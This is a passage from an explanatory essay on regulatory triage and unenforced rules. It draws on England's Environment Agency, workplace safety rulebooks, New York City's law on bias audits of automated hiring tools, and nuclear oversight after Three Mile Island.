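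Kaplaner and colleagues also interviewed environmental officials in Germany, Italy and Portugal to find out whether other agencies behave the same way. One Italian official said that requests from the European Union came first, then the ministry's, then the provinces', and everything else "when there is time". The interviews suggest that triage is common well beyond one American agency, but they cannot show how much it reduces enforcement.

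### England's Environment Agency

The Environment Agency regulates industrial pollution, waste and water use in England, and manages floods. Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025), in *The United Kingdom*, a chapter of their book *Triage Bureaucracy*, say that triage has become routine there. Between 2018 and 2023, inspections of businesses licensed to take water from the environment fell from 4,539 a year to 2,303. The agency now assesses the health of rivers and other waters every six years instead of every year. Based on 2020 figures, it would inspect the average English farm once every 263 years.

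That leaves little deterrence. By Becker's condition, if inspections always exposed violations and nothing else did, a farmer who saved £1,000 a year by breaking a rule would need to face a fine of £263,000 for the penalty alone to make complying worthwhile.

Staff said they were told, under an "incident triage project", to concentrate on serious pollution and leave minor incidents alone. One inspector said they no longer went out "unless there were dead fish floating everywhere". A former employee claimed that senior managers preferred not to look too hard for pollution, because they would be expected to act on what they found. Another official said the agency sometimes stops a task it is legally supposed to do because, if staff somehow keep it going, the government sees no reason to pay for it.

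The agency's funding changed more than the number of environmental policies did. Governments cut its core budget from 2010, and better pay elsewhere drew staff away. From 2014 to 2024 the agency hired 8,967 people and ended up with only 140 more than it started with. The United Kingdom had the smallest stock of environmental policies of any country in the book, and that stock grew more slowly after 2008. Still, one official described layers of policy that each looked small on arrival but together reached a tipping point, and Brexit brought new duties, including running a British emissions trading scheme.

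The agency managed a fast-growing rulebook with matching resources better than it later managed a slow-growing one without them. In the late 1990s and mid-2000s, European directives on waste water and river quality added a great deal of work. An official recalled that the agency also got most of the money it needed for this work, and Knill and colleagues judge that it coped well in those years.

The drop in inspections was counted, but the explanation for it relies on a few interviews and press reports, and people who talk to journalists about a struggling employer may be unhappier than their colleagues. A comparison in the same chapter supports the explanation a little. The Pensions Regulator, which oversees workplace pensions, took on public service pensions and several new kinds of scheme over the same period with hardly any triage. It has a narrow remit, a good reputation among potential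 recruits, and some income that does not depend directly on government funding. Knill and colleagues think these conditions protected it, although their account of how the regulator works draws largely on one interview, an evaluation by its parent department, and surveys of the organisations it deals with.

### How long rulebooks change what firms do

Firms can also run out of capacity, because a manager who spends the morning working out which regulations apply to a machine has less time to inspect it. *Safety regulation*, a literature review by Hale, Borys and Adams for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, explains how this can happen. It distinguishes requirements by how much they let the firm decide. A goal sets the result to achieve, such as a workplace free of injuries. A process requirement prescribes how to decide what to do, for example by assessing the risks before starting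 a new job. An action rule specifies the conduct itself, such as wearing a hard hat on a building site.

Action rules are the easiest to check, but a regulator needs many of them to cover the same ground, and each has exceptions that need further rules. After an accident, investigators look for a gap in the rules, and officials add more rules to fill it. OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia on workplace safety, notes that accidents in pastimes such as canoeing and hill walking now prompt the same reaction. Rule growth therefore comes from exceptions and accidents as well as from closing loopholes, which Ayres and Braithwaite blamed for much of it.

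In a firm that manages its own safety rules well, supervisors watch how people work and, when someone breaks a rule, ask whether the worker or the rule is at fault. If the rule does not fit the job, they rewrite it. Hale and colleagues argue that many detailed outside rules interrupt this process. The firm cannot rewrite a bad regulation, so its managers start by asking what the regulator requires instead of what could hurt someone. Lawyers gain influence over the engineers who understand the equipment. Workers and supervisors quietly ignore rules they find impractical, except when an inspector is there. Many small firms never read the rules and do whatever the inspector tells them on the next visit.

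Whether this loss is serious depends partly on what one thinks safety rules are for. Hale and Borys's *Working to rule, or working safely?* (2013) reviews research since 1986 and finds two opposed views. On the first, experts can work out the safe way to do a job in advance, and breaking the rules is bad behaviour that managers should stamp out. On the second, skilled workers keep a job safe by adapting rules to conditions nobody foresaw. An added rule closes a gap on the first view, but on the second it may leave workers less practised at using their judgement when no rule fits.

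How inspectors apply the rules matters too. In *Going by the Book* (1982), Bardach and Kagan argued that firms become resentful when inspectors insist on every rule regardless of the conditions at a site, much as Ayres and Braithwaite's taxpayer Smith did when threatened by the auditor.

Safety researchers use the term *safety clutter* for procedures, documents and meetings done in the name of safety that don't make work safer. Clutter can come from duplication, as when a contractor fills in nearly identical risk assessments for itself and its client. It can also come from applying a precaution where it isn't needed, such as requiring a permit meant for high-roof work to change a light bulb, or from specifying a task in more detail than safety requires. It tends to accumulate because adding a form after an accident is easy, while anyone who removes one risks being blamed for the next accident.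 Clutter wastes time and makes workers cynical, and they may come to treat the useful checks as carelessly as the useless ones. This resembles Locke's fear that tolerated breaches bring all the rules into contempt. But a firm's managers and clients can create clutter as well as the state, so repealing regulations might leave much of it in place.

*Symbolic compliance* occurs when a firm adopts the documents and procedures a rule requires but doesn't change the conduct the rule is meant to change. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied it among American employers after the civil rights laws of the 1960s. The laws were vague about what counted as compliance, and many employers responded by setting up equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. These were visible signs of good faith, whether or not they changed whom the employer hired or promoted. A short, vague law, like a long rulebook,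 can therefore encourage firms to produce evidence of effort, because nobody can say exactly what else the law requires.

The evidence on firms is weaker than the evidence on agencies. Hale and colleagues present many of their claims as postulates, and the research behind them often describes how managers and workers respond to rules without measuring the effect on accidents. Their figure that senior managers spend 25% of their time on compliance comes from what companies told an Australian business lobby. They also cite a quantitative study of American electricity companies, which found that productivity was higher under flexible environmental rules and lower under inflexible ones, but higher productivity doesn't show that workplaces were safer. The finding from California that government inspections reduced injuries in workplaces with long rulebooks is evidence on the other side. Detailed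 rules may distract firms from some hazards, but enforcing them still prevented harm.

Broad rules can cost the regulator more to enforce than detailed ones, and switching to them would suit some firms better than others. According to Hale and colleagues, large firms with complex technology tend to like the freedom to write their own procedures for meeting a goal. Small firms usually ask for clear and simple instructions, because they have nobody to work out what a general duty means for them.

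The Dutch government has tried a compromise that resembles enforced self-regulation. Employers and unions in an industry write a catalogue of good practice, the labour inspectorate approves and enforces it, and the government promises to repeal the detailed regulations that the catalogue replaces. There may be as many detailed rules as before, but firms are more likely to see them as their own.

### Raising capacity instead of cutting rules

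A government can close a gap between its rules and its capacity to enforce them by cutting rules or adding capacity. England has recently tried adding capacity for water regulation. The UK government increased funding for the Environment Agency's work on water pollution by 64% and proposed a levy on water companies to pay for enforcement. The agency's water enforcement team grew from 41 posts in 2023 to 195 by March 2026, according to Mitchell's *EA reports fivefold increase in its water enforcement team*.

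The Environment Agency's *Inspections target smashed with 10,000 health checks on water network* (2026) reports over 10,000 inspections of water company sites in a year, up from 4,600 the year before. Inspectors found more than 3,000 breaches of permit conditions, which suggests that many of the extra visits were worthwhile. Parliament did not have to repeal any rules to achieve this increase, and it gave the agency new enforcement powers at the same time.

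It is less clear whether companies now behave better. Inspectors found a problem on 22% of visits, down from 25% the year before, and the agency credits its closer scrutiny. That may be right, but an agency with few inspectors will usually visit the most suspicious sites first, and when it doubles its visits it has to include less suspicious ones. The share could then fall even if no company had changed anything. Inspecting a random sample of sites each year would separate the two explanations.

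New funding can also lead to triage. The Independent reported that the agency's general government grant fell in 2025/26 as charges to water companies replaced it. Those charges can fund inspections of water companies, but they are a less natural source of money for investigating illegal waste dumping. The government also plans to raise farm inspections to 6,000 a year by 2029, which would be a large improvement on inspecting each farm once every 263 years.

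English local councils have a more general protection, the New Burdens Doctrine, which requires a central department that gives councils a new duty to fund it in full. Knill and colleagues think this is one reason why councils neglect fewer of their environmental tasks than the Environment Agency does. But the councils' national association warns that environmental health departments could take on more duties only by neglecting existing ones. Most councils also report trouble keeping environmental staff, and funding for a new duty is of limited use if they can't hire people to carry it out.

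A government can expand its capacity to enforce rules, but this takes years of funding and training, and a later government can reverse it. This is the strongest practical argument for restraint in adding rules. A legislature can pass a rule in an afternoon and is unlikely to repeal it, while the budget for enforcing it comes up for renewal every year.

### Would cheap paperwork make verification cheap?

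The Institute for Law and AI argued in January 2026 that AI may make compliance cheap. An AI system could find the rules that apply to a firm, draft its risk assessments and keep its records up to date. Small firms might gain the most, since Hale and colleagues find that compliance costs fall hardest on firms without specialist staff. If firms could follow 200 rules as easily as ten, one of the main objections to long rulebooks would be much weaker.

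But the cost of compliance has at least two parts, the paperwork and the safety work that the paperwork is supposed to describe. Suppose a rule requires a firm to maintain its safety valves and keep a file on the maintenance. The file costs $0.4m a year, the maintenance costs $0.6m, and the fine for a violation is $5m. An official can see from the office that a file is missing, so a firm without one has a 60% chance of being fined. A firm with a convincing file but neglected valves is caught only if an inspector visits, and the chance of that is 10%.

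| What the firm does | Paperwork | Maintenance | Expected penalty | Total | Total if AI cuts paperwork to $0.04m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $3m | $3m | $3m |
| File only | $0.4m | $0 | $0.5m | $0.9m | $0.54m |
| File and maintenance | $0.4m | $0.6m | $0 | $1m | $0.64m |

A firm that cares only about money keeps the file and neglects the valves. When AI makes the paperwork ten times cheaper, the firm saves $0.36m and still neglects the valves, because both of its realistic options have become cheaper by the same amount. Let *w* be the cost of the paperwork, *k* the cost of the safety work, *p* the chance that the regulator detects and punishes an empty file, and *F* the fine. The firm does the safety work if

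*w* + *k* ≤ *w* + *p* × *F*

and *w* cancels out. Cheap paperwork makes firms more likely to have a file, but it gives them no new reason to make the file true.

AI could change the result in other ways. The firm would do the work if software that predicts valve failures brought the cost of maintenance below $0.5m, or if the regulator raised the chance of detecting an empty file above 12%. The regulator might use AI to do that, for example by comparing maintenance files with purchase records to find firms that report replacing valves they never bought. This would depend on whether the regulator has information that the firm cannot easily make up.

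Automation makes some rules easier to enforce at scale. Power plants in the Acid Rain Program had instruments that continuously measured the gases in their chimneys and reported directly to the Environmental Protection Agency. A computer can easily compare those readings with a limit, however many plants there are. Somebody still has to make sure the instruments are accurate and nobody has tampered with them. Limberg and colleagues make the same point about carbon trading, where officials must check the data that plant operators send in. But checking an instrument now and then takes much less time than measuring the emissions by hand.

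For many safety rules, no instrument measures compliance. To find out whether a risk assessment is sound or workers follow the manual, an inspector usually has to visit, ask questions and compare the answers with the file. AI may make the file less informative. A detailed assessment of a particular plant used to be some evidence that a competent person had walked around it. If software can write an equally convincing one from a floor plan, the regulator has more reason to visit.

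Overloaded agencies may find that hard to do. In the Phase 1 regions of the Acid Rain Program, officials who were short of time made fewer visits and checked slightly more documents from the office. If firms use AI to send a similar agency large numbers of well-written files, and the agency uses AI to help read them, its staff could review far more firms each year without visiting any more of them. If a proper visit takes two days, visiting 100 firms takes 200 working days, regardless of what the firms paid for their paperwork.

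## What unenforced rules do

An unenforced rule can do harm or good, depending on how people other than inspectors and prosecutors respond to it. An employee who sees a breach has to decide whether to report it, and a judge may have to decide whether the firm was careless. In Becker's model, by contrast, a rule that nobody enforces has no effect, so repealing it would change nothing.

### When a strict law silences informants

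Regulators learn of many violations from informants. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017) cites 2014 figures from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which show that tips led to 42.2% of initial detections of fraud, while law enforcement agencies made only 2.2%. The paper presents a model in which a law can fail because it discourages informants.

In the model, each firm has a preferred level of some harmful behaviour, such as hiding income from the tax office, and is paired at random with a business partner. Partners do worse the more their behaviour differs, since two firms will struggle to keep a sale off the books if only one wants to. The law sets a maximum level, and a firm that obeys it can report a partner that doesn't. The partner then pays a fine and has to come down to the legal maximum. A firm that is breaking the law doesn't report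 its partner, because an investigation would expose it too.

A violator's risk therefore depends on how many others obey. If the government finds a share *g* of violations by itself, and a share *s* of firms obey and report, the chance of getting caught is

*g* + (1 − *g*) × *s*

Suppose inspectors find 5% of violations, and each firm has a partner that reports its violations if the partner itself obeys. Obeying costs $1m and the fine is $2m. If 80% of firms obey, a violator has an 81% chance of getting caught and an expected penalty of $1.62m, so obeying is cheaper. If only 20% obey, the chance falls to 24% and the expected penalty to $0.48m, so violating is cheaper. Obeying becomes cheaper once about 47% of firms obey. This arithmetic leaves out the cost of differing from a partner, but Acemoglu and Jackson's full model also has more than one stable outcome unless the fine is very high.

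A stricter law makes obeying more expensive, so fewer firms obey and fewer can report. Total harm can rise or fall, because firms that still obey behave better than before and firms that stop obeying behave worse. If a partner's bad behaviour hurts a firm badly enough, a stricter law instead reduces lawbreaking, because the firm obeys so that it can report.

Whether people obey a new limit can also depend on how quickly it is introduced. Acemoglu and Jackson consider a society in which people care a lot about matching their partners' behaviour and the government rarely detects violations. If the legislature suddenly sets a limit far below normal behaviour, everyone breaks the law at first. Older firms, which the law exempts, could report newer ones, but they would then have to deal with partners who behave very differently from them. If the legislature reaches the same limit in small steps,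 everyone obeys at each step. In a plain-language summary, they give the example of smoking bans, which began in public places such as restaurants and cinemas and later reached offices.

They also extend the model to two laws, which suggests how tolerated breaches might weaken all the other rules, as Locke feared. A firm that breaks either law can no longer safely report violations of the other, since an official following up its pollution complaint may also look at its tax records. A second law that is too strict therefore increases violations of the first. But one about as strict as the first reduces them, because firms have an extra reason to comply. On this account, adding a rule can strengthen the existing ones if most firms are willing to keep it.

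In this model, widespread lawbreaking causes the harm, so a rule that most firms obey does no harm even if inspectors never check compliance. Where a law has made most people lawbreakers, Acemoglu and Jackson would relax it before spending more on enforcement. An amnesty for violators who report others would also help. These results are theoretical, and the model may overstate how reluctant employees of large companies are to report violations, since an employee who reports her employer has often broken no law herself.

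### Does visible rule-breaking spread?

In *The Spreading of Disorder* (2008), Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg tested something close to Locke's claim. They ran six field experiments in the Dutch city of Groningen on whether people who see or hear that others have broken one rule become more likely to break a different one.

| Sign that others had broken a rule | What the researchers counted | Without the sign | With the sign |
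|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti beside a "no graffiti" notice | Cyclists who dropped a flyer left on their handlebars | 33% | 69% |
| Bicycles locked to a fence despite a ban | People who went through a gap in the fence despite a no-entry notice | 27% | 82% |
| Shopping trolleys left in a car park despite a notice | Drivers who dropped a flyer left on their car | 30% | 58% |
| The sound of illegal fireworks | Cyclists who dropped a flyer | 52% | 80% |
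| Graffiti on a letterbox | People who took an envelope with a visible €5 note | 13% | 27% |
| Litter around a letterbox | People who took the same kind of envelope | 13% | 25% |

These effects are large. A later paper by the same researchers, *The Reversal Effect of Prohibition Signs* (2011), found that where people could see violations, a sign announcing the ban made them more likely to misbehave. A rule that people openly break may therefore be worse than no rule.

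Wicherts and Bakker (2014) question this evidence in *Broken Windows, Mediocre Methods, and Substandard Statistics*. They object that the observers knew which condition they were watching, that the conditions may have differed in other ways, and that passers-by could copy one another, so the samples are less informative than their size suggests. Keuschnigg and Wolbring (2015) ran three similar field experiments in Germany, reported in *Disorder, Social Capital, and Norm Violation*. They also found that violations encouraged further violations, but only where breaking the rule brought little gain. In a 2019 meta-analysis, O'Brien, Farrell and Welsh found no consistent evidence that neighbourhood disorder makes residents more aggressive. Aggression is a different outcome from littering, but this finding counts against the broader idea that small breaches lead to serious ones.

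The German finding matters most for regulation. Keeping a flyer until the next bin takes almost no effort, while following a safety rule may cost a firm millions. A firm's staff might start to skip log entries once they see that nobody reads them, but the firm is less likely to give up a major safety system because a competitor has broken some other rule. The firm may not know about the breach, since most regulatory violations happen where outsiders can't see them.

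### Choosing whom to prosecute

An unenforced rule also lets officials choose whom to punish. Suppose a firm has a 2% chance of breaking each rule in a given year, independently of the others. With ten rules, it has an 18% chance of breaking at least one. With 200, the chance is 98%, so an official who wants to penalise a particular firm, perhaps because it has criticised the agency, can almost always find grounds. This is a drawback of a long rulebook even if each rule in it is sensible.

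Officials can leave a rule largely unenforced for decades and still use it against people who challenge it openly, as they did with Connecticut's 1879 ban on contraceptives. The state hardly ever applied the ban, and drugstores sold contraceptives openly. In 1961 the Supreme Court declined to rule on it in *Poe v. Ullman*, largely because nobody seemed at risk of prosecution. Later that year, campaigners opened a birth control clinic in New Haven. The police soon arrested its director and its medical director, and a court fined each of them $100. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965).

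Courts provide only limited protection against selective enforcement. Since *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), an American defendant who alleges racially selective prosecution must produce evidence that prosecutors did not prosecute similar people of another race before the court will order prosecutors to hand over their files. An agency can reduce the danger of selective enforcement by publishing its enforcement priorities and warning the whole industry before it starts enforcing a neglected rule. It will still need some discretion, for example to strike the kind of bargain with firms that Heyes and Rickman describe.

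### Coordination and disapproval

Some rules work without sanctions because people want to know what others will do. Richard McAdams, a law professor, makes this argument in *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015). Two drivers approaching a junction both want to go first, but each would rather give way than crash. A yield sign facing one of them lets both predict who will go first, even if no police officer is watching. When McAdams and Janice Nadler tested the idea in 2005 with a laboratory game of this kind, players tended to follow a suggestion from a third party who had no power to reward or punish them.

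This works only if the parties want to coordinate. If a firm is willing to be careful as long as its competitors are, it may need only a rule that lets it predict what they will do. But a firm that gains by cutting corners no matter what its competitors do, like the factory in Scholz's prisoner's dilemma, has no reason to follow an unenforced rule.

People can also learn from a rule that others disapprove of something. Cass Sunstein, another law professor, argued in *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996) that laws can change social norms in this way. One of his examples is the requirement to clean up after one's dog, which officials rarely enforce. The law gives neighbours the confidence to object, and owners may comply to avoid embarrassment. Patricia Funk's *Is There an Expressive Function of Law?* (2007) found some statistical evidence in Switzerland, where turnout fell significantly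 when cantons abolished compulsory voting, although the fine for not voting had been only symbolic.

This account fits the nursing-home managers in Ayres and Braithwaite who made costly changes because the law required them, although the regulator never prosecuted. But inspectors did visit and argue for the changes, so the case is evidence about rules without punishment, and much weaker evidence about rules that no official mentions.

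### Lawsuits, employees and later governments

People harmed by a violation can sometimes use the rule in court even if the agency ignores it. In many American states, breaking a safety statute counts as negligence in itself if the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the victim from that kind of accident. New York's highest court applied this principle in *Martin v. Herzog* (1920) to a man who drove a buggy after dark without the lights the law required. Suppose breaking a rule gives a firm a 1% chance each year of causing an accident with $200m in damages, and victims would win half of such cases. The firm then expects to pay $1m a year even if no inspector visits. Lawsuits deter less if victims can't trace the harm to the firm, or if the damages would exceed the firm's assets.

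A rule can also protect an employee who reports a breach. California's labour code, for example, bars employers from retaliating against an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. If the state repeals a rule because nobody enforces it, an employee who reports the same dangerous conduct may lose that protection.

A later government may also decide to enforce a neglected rule. Ayres and Braithwaite report that in 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement under the Clean Water Act was at 27% of its 1977 peak. After a public backlash, it was 30% above the 1977 level by 1984. OSHA imposed no penalties above $100,000 in President Reagan's first term and 57 in his second, despite severe staff cuts. The agencies could increase enforcement this quickly because the laws were still in force. If Congress had repealed them in 1982,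 it would have had to pass them again first. A firm building a plant to last thirty years has some reason to follow even a neglected rule, since it can't expect every government in that time to neglect it.

### New York City's law on automated hiring

New York City has a well-documented example of an unenforced AI rule. The City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) covers employers that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. It took effect in July 2023, after two delays. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year. They must also publish the results and tell candidates about the software. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

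The auditor calculates *impact ratios*, which compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 may justify investigation. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the software.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 with openings in the city at the time, they found 14 audits (about 5%) and 12 notices (about 4%).

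These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. The city's definition covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An employer without a published audit may have no such software, may have decided that the law doesn't apply to it, or may have hidden the audit deep in its website. A missing notice doesn't prove a violation either, because an employer can send it by email or post. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, because an outsider can confirm that an employer has complied but not that it hasn't. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

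Employers also had a reason not to publish bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test. Some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer that publishes a poor ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. Wright and colleagues calculate that an employer that ignores the law risks at most $547,500 a year in theory, while a discrimination case could cost far more. The risk of lawsuits, which can push companies to follow an unenforced safety rule, discouraged employers from following this unenforced disclosure rule.

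The law still had some effect. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 public reports covering 116 bias audits by November 2024, most of which would presumably not exist without it. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used AI hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that other employers avoided them too, even though nobody was enforcing the law. It is unclear whether avoiding the tools helped applicants, because human recruiters can also be biased and no law requires employers to publish their selection rates.

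### The comptroller's audit and the changes of 2026

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the agency responsible for the law, told the city council that it had received few complaints and was taking an "education-first approach". In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement, which found one reason for the lack of complaints. Auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer.

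The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. All 32 had published an audit, so they had at least tried to comply. Neither review covered employers that had published none.

Sources disagree on whether the department could have looked for those employers. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the comptroller believes the law does allow this. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations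 without a complaint or to study why there were so few complaints.

The department's capacity grew in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a reputation for aggressive enforcement, and a plan to add 71 positions to a staff of 450. In September he announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. That autumn the department issued a policy statement warning companies about harmful uses of algorithms, and in October it proposed a rule that companies can't escape liability under the city's consumer protection laws by blaming their technology. Local Law 144 may now compete with the department's other priorities, such as prices, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay, but Levine can start enforcing it without a new law from the council.

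Meanwhile, the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. A change in state law may matter more to employers. Since December 2025, the state's human rights law has expressly allowed claims over practices with a discriminatory effect, whatever the employer intended, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. This gives employers more reason to test their software and fix any bias, but also to keep a bad result private.

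### When to keep an unenforced rule

A legislature deciding whether to keep an unenforced rule should first find out how many firms obey it. If most do, keeping the rule does little harm, and firms that obey it can safely report those that don't. If most firms break it, the legislature should ask whether the rule prevents a serious harm. There is little reason to keep a widely broken rule against something harmless, since it deters informants and gives officials a pretext for punishing whomever they like. If the harm is serious, repeal would make the harmful conduct legal, so it makes more sense to begin with a limit that most firms will accept and tighten it in announced steps.

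A rule is also more effective if somebody besides the regulator can act on it. An employee, a customer or an injured person must be able to tell that a firm has broken the rule, and must have somewhere to complain. Local Law 144 did little to make either possible. The council could fix much of the problem by requiring every large employer to declare each year whether it uses hiring software that the law covers. Anyone could then see when a declaration was missing. Some employers would declare falsely, but their recruiters would know and could report the false declaration.

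If few firms obey a rule and no outsider can use it, the main reason left to keep it is a realistic prospect of later enforcement. An agency that expects more staff next year, or that could act quickly after an accident, has good reason to keep an unenforced rule about a serious danger. It should tell firms when it will begin checking, so that they have time to comply and officials are less able to single out particular firms.

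## Rules and enforcement in nuclear power, offshore drilling and banking

Violations of New York's hiring law are probably common, and each does limited harm, so officials could change how they enforce it and see whether more employers comply. Regulators of nuclear plants, oil rigs and large banks can rarely learn this way. The firms they oversee may go decades without a serious failure and then have one that kills people or costs billions of dollars. Much of what people believe about rules in these industries therefore comes from a handful of disasters. Two of the best-known arguments against long rulebooks, in the official report on the Three Mile Island accident and in a 2012 speech about banking, were responses to such disasters.

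### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor's core melted. The accident had very minor health effects nearby, but it remains the worst in American commercial nuclear power.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) found that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not made mistakes. It noted a "preoccupation with regulations" in the industry. The rules had become so complex that plant owners, their suppliers and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made immense efforts to ensure compliance, and had come to equate compliance with safety. The commission concluded that rules in such volume "can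 serve as a negative factor in nuclear safety".

Its main example was engineers' choice of which accidents to study. They had analysed in great detail what they considered the worst equipment failure, the sudden break of a huge pipe, and assumed that a plant able to survive it needed little analysis of smaller breaks. But a large break happens so fast that automatic systems have to deal with it, while a combination of small faults develops slowly, and controlling it depends on operators who understand the plant. Small faults are also much more common.

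The operators had not received that kind of training. According to Time's *Energy*, the commission found that their training met the NRC's standards, but that the standards were "shallow". Stricter enforcement would not have helped, because the company already complied. Repealing other rules would have helped only if managers had spent the time saved on training. The case is therefore stronger evidence for rules about the right things than for fewer rules. The commission's claim that regulations crowded out attention to safety is plausible, but it came from testimony and investigation, and nobody measured the effect.

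The NRC had also neglected operating plants. The Kemeny Commission found it so preoccupied with licensing new ones that it had not put safety first. Officials could license a plant without solving a safety problem if they labelled the problem "generic", meaning that it affected several plants. This was dangerous policy triage, because it postponed problems that many plants shared. The NRC imposed the maximum legal fine for the accident, $155,000, while the clean-up cost about $1 billion.

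### Inspectors who live with the plant

After the accident, the NRC extended its *resident inspector* programme, which stations NRC inspectors on site, to every plant. Each plant now normally has two. They are there every working day, so they have some chance of seeing the brief acts that Norway's pollution inspectors would almost always miss.

In December 1979, the companies that ran the plants founded their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams that include experienced staff from other plants to evaluate each plant roughly every two years. INPO cannot fine anyone, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's mutual insurer uses INPO's ratings when setting premiums. The political scientist Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the companies policed one another because a second bad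 accident anywhere could have ruined them all.

Rees also showed how much INPO depended on the state. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and INPO's criticism then helped to force out the company's top managers. In his written vote, *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, NRC commissioner Crowell values INPO's work but considers it a complement to independent inspection, not a replacement.

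### Graded responses since 2000

Until 2000 the NRC gave plants periodic scores that many people considered subjective and inconsistent. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, a low score had few consequences. It could put a reactor on a watch list, and the Dresden plant in Illinois was on that list for nearly eight of the system's last ten years.

The Reactor Oversight Process, which replaced the scores in April 2000, rates every reactor each quarter. Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024) explains that the NRC combines its inspectors' findings with nearly two dozen performance indicators that plant owners submit, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. Staff grade each finding by its importance to safety, from green (very low) through white and yellow to red (high). The grades place the reactor in one of five columns. A reactor in the first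 column gets the standard inspections, those in the second and third get extra scrutiny from a regional office, and those in the fourth and fifth get attention from headquarters. The NRC can respond with anything from a meeting with managers to an order to shut down.

This is an enforcement pyramid, but the regulator escalates according to how dangerous a problem is, much more than how cooperative the firm seems. That answers much of Yeung's objection that the pyramid is unfair. As with Harrington's two groups, a plant that improves goes back to lighter inspection.

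The standard inspections take far more time than regulators in most industries can spend. They took about 2,165 hours per site a year in 2000 and 2,012 hours before the latest changes, according to the NRC staff paper *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026). Crowell points out that they rose to nearly 2,400 hours in between, from 2007 to 2012.

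American nuclear power is therefore close to a case of many rules reliably enforced, and its safety record has improved. Over 25 years, the yearly number of events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60%. Since 2020, emergency shutdowns have been about half as frequent as in the early 2000s, despite a slight recent rise. King gives several possible reasons, including modified equipment and better maintenance. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from enforcement, because there is no similar group of plants with fewer rules or fewer inspectors for comparison.

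Even this much inspection can miss serious damage. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The new oversight process had rated the plant well. A few months before the discovery, the NRC had let the owner postpone the inspection that would have revealed the damage.

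The system may also have serious drawbacks. The executive order that began the current overhaul blames regulation for the near-disappearance of new reactors. According to Power Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*, the order contrasts the 133 reactors authorised between 1954 and 1978 with the two that have entered operation from later approvals. Regulation probably explains part of that difference, but orders for reactors had already collapsed before the accident, as growth in electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose. Where utilities burned coal instead, the rules may also have caused deaths from air pollution, which nuclear inspectors would not record.

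### Cutting rules and inspections together

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, gave the NRC 18 months to complete a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The work covers 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter to the NRC from senior Democrats Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). In March 2026 the NRC expected to meet the 23 November deadline, according to *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (Nuclear News, 2026).

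By November the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had finished several of its rule changes. A new licensing framework for reactors of any type became final in March. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes an October rule that lets applicants reuse evidence from government demonstration reactors. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* covers the new procedures for contested hearings that the NRC published on 3 November. Two weeks later the NRC published a rule narrowing the work of its independent safety advisers. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* reports that the rule will take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

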